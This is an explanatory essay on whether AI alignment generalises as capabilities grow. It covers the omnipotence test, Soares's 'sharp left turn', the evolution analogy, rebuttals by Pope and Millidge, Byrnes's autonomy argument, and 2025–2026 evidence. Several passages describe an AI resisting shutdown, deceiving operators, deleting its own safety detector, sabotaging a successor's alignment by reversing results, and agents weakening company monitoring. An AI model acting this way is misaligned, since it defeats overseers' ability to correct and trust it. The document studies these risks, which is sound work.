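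Arbital rejects the comparison with theism. A con man's reason for cultivating a warm handshake is obvious enough that anyone could have predicted it, but nobody who had never heard of smallpox would expect a benevolent superintelligence to create it, and the arguments that one might have done so are strained. This answers the charge of general scepticism well. The example of the self-driving car is also weaker than it looks, because people had independent reasons to think that such a system could not plan a deception, including how its engineers built it.

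Danaher's question about standards still has some merit. As AI becomes more general, it gets harder to tell from its design what it can't do. Developers then rely more on tests of its abilities, which a deceptive system would have reason to fail.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a remedy in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* that doesn't rely on guesses about what an AI can do. He asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. The AI passes this "omni test" if it would stay aligned, or at least fail safely. If it would do something terrible, they should treat that as a bug even if they are sure it will never have such power.

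He compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the planets won't line up for a hundred years, NASA would conclude that the rocket's program handles some general case wrongly, and fix it.

Programmers might plan to watch an AI for unexpected capability gains and press a pause button if they see one. This plan assumes that no gain can happen faster than they can react. Yudkowsky wants the AI itself to detect any new ability that nobody has vetted, and to pause until a programmer approves its use. He wants this even if a gain that fast seems improbable and has never happened before.

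He also recommends a list of allowed plans instead of a list of forbidden ones. In the smile example, developers who allow only "help people with their tasks" get *V* = +5 no matter how many new actions the AI discovers. But useful new actions also have to wait for approval.

For an AI to follow such a list, it must generalise cautiously from the examples people give it. Another Arbital discussion gives the example of making a safe burrito. Developers could show the AI a burrito with botulinum toxin and label it bad, but then they would have to think of every other poison too. They would prefer to show it good burritos and have it stay close to those. Christiano (2016) commented on this example that it was critical to distinguish between different things developers might hope for.

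Yudkowsky allows precautions that depend on limits on what the AI can do, but only as a second line of defence. For example, developers might first design an AI that does not try to open unapproved channels to the outside world, and then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

The detector is vulnerable because it is also a safety measure and must keep working after the jump. The code that suspended the AI for bad thoughts worked until a smarter version of the AI deleted it. A pause that the AI triggers itself is reliable only if the AI has no reason to remove it, and ensuring that is a large part of the alignment problem. The detector must also recognise a new ability before the AI uses it, which is hard if the ability comes from combining several approved ones. The omni test helps expose a hidden assumption about speed, but is less helpful in showing how to build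 a system that doesn't depend on that assumption.

A commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* raises a different kind of objection. The archived copy does not name him, but a later comment calls him Paul, and he is probably Paul Christiano, who was commenting on Arbital's alignment pages at the time. He asks whether an AI made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems, must stay safe even if one part or system becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thinks that would be nice to have but very ambitious. He does not expect large gaps in power to go unnoticed in normal operation, so whether it is worth designing for them depends on how likely they are. He also anticipates the reply that nobody can know which gaps are small enough to be safe, and says that people can specify this fairly precisely.

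The reply, also unsigned, is that a system is badly designed if it becomes dangerous when part A gets much smarter than part B. Its developers should have made it detect when A gets too far ahead and then limit A or shut down safely. The writer asks what would keep the system safe otherwise. A third commenter points out that Paul had called such a gap unlikely and had not said it would be safe.

That is a fair reading, and it means the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If people can say precisely how large a gap is safe, they have much of what they need to build the detector. But the objection also relies on somebody noticing the gap, and the observers it mentions are the AI systems that design new AI systems. It is therefore reassuring only to the extent that those systems are themselves aligned.

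## From rapid capability gain to the "sharp left turn"

Arbital uses a scale from 1 to 10 for how surprised we should be if an AI behaves well during development and badly once it is stronger. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares gave what amounts to a 1. He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will start working far outside the situations its developers trained it in, and that its alignment will predictably fail at the same moment. He called this the "sharp left turn".

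### Soares's argument

Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, they don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The team concludes that alignment was easy after all.

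Then one system begins to master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still works. But its training to accept being shut down fails, and it now tries to avoid shutdown and deceives the operators when this is useful.

Soares argues that capabilities generalize and alignment doesn't, even though both came from the same sort of training, because good capabilities form an "attractor well", like a hollow that a ball rolls into from any starting point. Very different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, because the same logic underlies all of them. Nothing similar pulls the AI's goals towards its developers' goals. Competence can even work against alignment, because an AI that plans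 well will notice that it can't achieve much if it is switched off.

Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He writes that when an AI has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions and training corrects the belief, but no such feedback corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every test and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

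*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with two small flaws. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hunch that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. Eventually the AI uses such an answer in code that models a suspension bridge, the model comes out wrong, and the AI has its own reasons to find the mistake. Now suppose that training meant to make the AI nice also leaves it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The AI may notice this desire, but can judge it only by the values it already has. It might drop the desire, keep it, or merge it with niceness into something new.

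The post adds that training may select against good values from the start. An AI with human-like empathy might spend some effort wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time. It would then score slightly worse than an AI that cared only about solving them.

The two-barrels comparison warns against any inference from a weak AI to a strong one, whether about its skills or its values. Soares's explanation goes further by giving a reason to expect the skills to carry over and the values not to. But he concludes more than this reason supports, since it implies that an AI won't repair faulty values on its own, not that its values must be faulty. If a capable AI tends to keep whatever goals it has, one with good goals should want to keep those too. Soares therefore also needs to show that training gives an AI only shallow habits of good behaviour. His main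 evidence for this comes from human evolution.

### Which claims need a fast transition

Soares's "sharp left turn" involves intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous". Some readers have taken him to be describing recursive self-improvement, but he says he isn't, and people far outdo other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. A later review of his post, *Sharp Left Turn*, says that even people in the field miss the post's main point, which is that specific dynamics could break alignment, not merely that capabilities have generalized better than alignment so far.

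In August 2022 the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors split the argument into separate claims. Two are optional, and only some of the claims depend on how fast capabilities grow.

| Claim | Does it need a fast transition? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities extend to many domains that nobody trained the AI for | No |
| They extend to all these domains at the same time (optional) | No, since they could all improve together slowly |
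| They extend in a sudden jump (optional) | Yes, this is a claim of discontinuity |
| Alignment techniques that used to work stop working | No, though a jump leaves less chance to find out beforehand |
| People fail to prevent the transition or to align the AI during it | Only if they fail because they didn't notice in time |

People could also notice the problem and still fail to solve it in time, even with years to work on it, if alignment research moves slowly enough. So the argument can hold without a discontinuity, but it is much weaker if capabilities grow slowly and researchers use the time well.

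Krakovna and her co-authors also suggest ways a jump could happen. An AI might improve steadily at many skills while lacking one that the others depend on. For example, it might plan well but not understand that it is an AI, or how its training and deployment work. Once it learned this, it could apply its existing planning ability to its own situation. Or developers might give an AI a lasting memory, and its knowledge might build up to a critical point that no earlier test had reached. They don't say how likely any of these mechanisms is.

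One author later judged that the broader case for worrying about AI needs only a weak version of the claim about alignment techniques. For instance, tools for reading an AI's internal reasoning might fail to detect deception. But the author expected most such failures to have causes other than the techniques being fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. That would make the problem look more like ordinary engineering, provided people have time for it.

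### Human evolution as evidence about alignment

Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes, whether through their own children or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who get hungry and enjoy sex, not people who care about genetic fitness itself, but those drives had much the same effect in the conditions of the time. When people later became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Byrnes points out that anyone who wanted to maximise their genetic fitness would pay a lot of money to be a sperm donor.

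Soares uses this as the central analogy for AI. Our ancestors' behaviour looked well aligned with reproduction until their capabilities grew and the two diverged.

Some people dispute that human goals have diverged very far from genetic fitness. Byrnes summarises replies by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most still want children. Our descendants might even colonise the universe, which would be a great success for human genes. But in most countries women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population stable. Byrnes thinks the question has no real answer, since evolution had no intentions to compare the result with.

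Quintin Pope raised a more damaging objection in 2023, arguing that humanity's leap had a cause specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life but passes on almost nothing except its genes. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, compared with one round of genetic selection. Once people could teach their children, passing on even one part in 10,000 of this learning was enough to make culture advance roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

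AI developers can't get a comparable gain by saving learning that used to be wasted, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI could speed up AI research or seek out its own training data. But he expects a smaller leap from either, and one that developers could study beforehand on existing systems.

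This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a jump in AI just because humans made one. It is less relevant to alignment, because an AI could gradually become far more capable than humans and its goals might still fail to hold once it did.

On alignment, Pope separately argues that people who use condoms are the product of a new training run on different data, not a trained system changing its behaviour in new surroundings. Their brains have learned from the modern world since birth, rather than learning how to live in prehistoric Africa and then moving to a modern city. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) replies that if values depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods should worry about what values they will get.

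Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would count this against Soares, so what actually happened must count for him to some degree. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Evolution is a single case, and it could not tell our ancestors what it was selecting for, whereas developers can at least describe to a language model what they want.

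### The case that alignment generalizes further

Other researchers think Soares has the asymmetry backwards. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) notes that developers who train language models on human feedback often use a reward model, a program that scores the main model's answers according to what people would prefer. The reward model can be a small addition to the main model, and it seems to work well with little training of its own. Millidge takes this as a sign that judging results is easier than producing them.

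There are also theoretical reasons to think so. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume it's bad and leave it alone, but caution won't help it build something it doesn't know how to build. Millidge adds that young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. In Byrnes's example, a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one.

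All this makes it likely that a capable AI will understand human values. Soares would agree, but he says in advance that this won't reassure him. He doubts that the AI will act on its understanding, since people understand genetic fitness and still use condoms. Millidge admits not fully knowing how developers can instil values in the kind of AI they are likely to build.

Millidge also concedes that a reward model may have weak spots, which a much more powerful AI could find if it directly optimised for a high score. This is another example of Goodhart's Curse. If the reward model badly overrates one plan in 10,000, an AI that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 of these. So the reward model can be far more reliable than the AI on ordinary cases and still fail on the plan the AI picks.

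### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much the AI does without people. He divides intellectual progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can do all three, and they come out knowing more mathematics. Humanity has done the same on a larger scale. People have roughly the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside help.

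Millidge's view is plausible while people still do much of the selecting, because somebody can say whether they want each new option the work turns up. An AI that runs the whole loop alone keeps generating options and ideas that nobody considered during training. Its skills should cope with these, because it can still use experiments and logic to learn what works, but it has no similar way to correct its values.

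Byrnes illustrates the developers' position by replacing evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans, tests them in prehistoric Africa and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She gives them a taste for sweet food and a drive to explore, both sensible choices at the time. When she returns, people are eating ice cream and exploring video-game worlds from their sofas. Ev is a better stand-in for a developer than natural selection because she chooses the drives on purpose. But she never checks on the humans while she is away, whereas developers can supervise an AI while it works.

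Byrnes doubts that they will keep this up. A company that wants an AI to run a business needs it to work out new things in areas nobody could have predicted. He also doubts that AI can solve the problem for us beforehand. He can imagine AI tools making alignment researchers perhaps 50 per cent more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the kind of autonomous AI that creates the danger. OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026 imply less than a doubling, so they don't yet contradict him.

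Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not run the full loop to any significant degree. Agents have since taken over more of the loop, mostly where they can easily check the results. Byrnes guessed that the change would take longer than a single training run, maybe a couple of years, and that people would waste the time. He leans towards pessimism but doesn't regard failure as certain.

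His distinction explains much of the disagreement, because Millidge's evidence comes from supervised systems and Soares's prediction is about unsupervised ones. Developers can also use it by tracking how long an AI works, and how far it gets into unfamiliar territory, before a person reviews what it is doing.

### Learning from one generation of models to the next

One commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful because AI has been improving fairly smoothly. If each model is only about 10 per cent more capable than the last, methods that worked on one will probably work on the next. If something turns out to be missing, developers can then add it to the training data or the written rules for the model's behaviour. They can also use each aligned model to help align its successor.

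Byrnes bluntly paraphrased this as saying that there hasn't been a sharp left turn yet, so there will never be one. The commenter objected that the point was how fast a turn would come, not whether it would. They turned out to agree on a good deal. Byrnes's more important reply is that autonomous learning is a separate way for AI to improve. LLMs have got better because people keep giving them more data, more computing power and better training methods. We can infer little from that smooth record about a system that improves by working things out for itself, as humanity did.

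Passing alignment from one model to the next also has to work many times in a row. If each handover has a 98 per cent chance of success, the chance that the first 20 all succeed is only about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰). If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, that rises to about 98 per cent. Developers can improve these odds by catching a failed handover and trying again. But a misaligned model that helps to build its successor could sabotage the work, perhaps just by reversing the sign of a few experimental results, and then the later checks would be compromised too.

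It is also not clear that the steps between models are staying small. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person, and this length doubles every few months. Every doubling is the same size on a logarithmic scale, but in hours, going from 12 to 24 adds as much as all earlier progress. METR's measure doesn't show which comparison matters for safety, because it doesn't measure how hard the AI's work is to check.

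### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most direct test would track alignment across successive generations of models, but there is little evidence of this kind. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave under pressure, covers 37 behaviours but leaves tracking successive releases to future work. Scores on most behaviours tended to rise and fall together, and only self-preservation went against this pattern. An overall alignment score could therefore be a poor guide to self-preservation, a behaviour Soares predicts will cause trouble.

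*Emergent misalignment* is the finding that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes an experiment with full, mini and nano versions of a model. The models were first made misaligned, using either trivia or computer code, and then trained to be aligned again. The first round of training sharply increased harmfulness at every size, and the second partly or fully reversed the increase.

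The average misalignment score was 0.71 for the trivia models and 0.39 for the code models. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.40. Larger models seemed more susceptible, in line with 2025 work by Betley and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues.

This offers some support to both sides, since greater capability may make alignment easier to break, but ordinary training may be able to repair it. However, a larger model from the same family is not a new generation, and the experimenters caused the misalignment on purpose. The models' descriptions of their own intentions also closely matched their behaviour, so the misaligned ones more or less admitted to being misaligned. An AI waiting for its chance to betray people would hide its intentions, and realigning one that resisted might be much harder.

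Recent events outside the laboratory are also hard to interpret. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Soares expects this sort of constraint to break, but OpenAI noticed the change, and an agent can remove an obstacle because it is too persistent at its task, without wanting to escape control. The account also doesn't compare these agents with weaker ones, so it can't show that growing capability was the cause.

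Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These employees have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which gives their worry some weight. But without published tests, outsiders can't tell whether alignment training failed on the new models or whether the same flaws do more damage in a more capable system. They also can't tell whether more training would fix the flaws.
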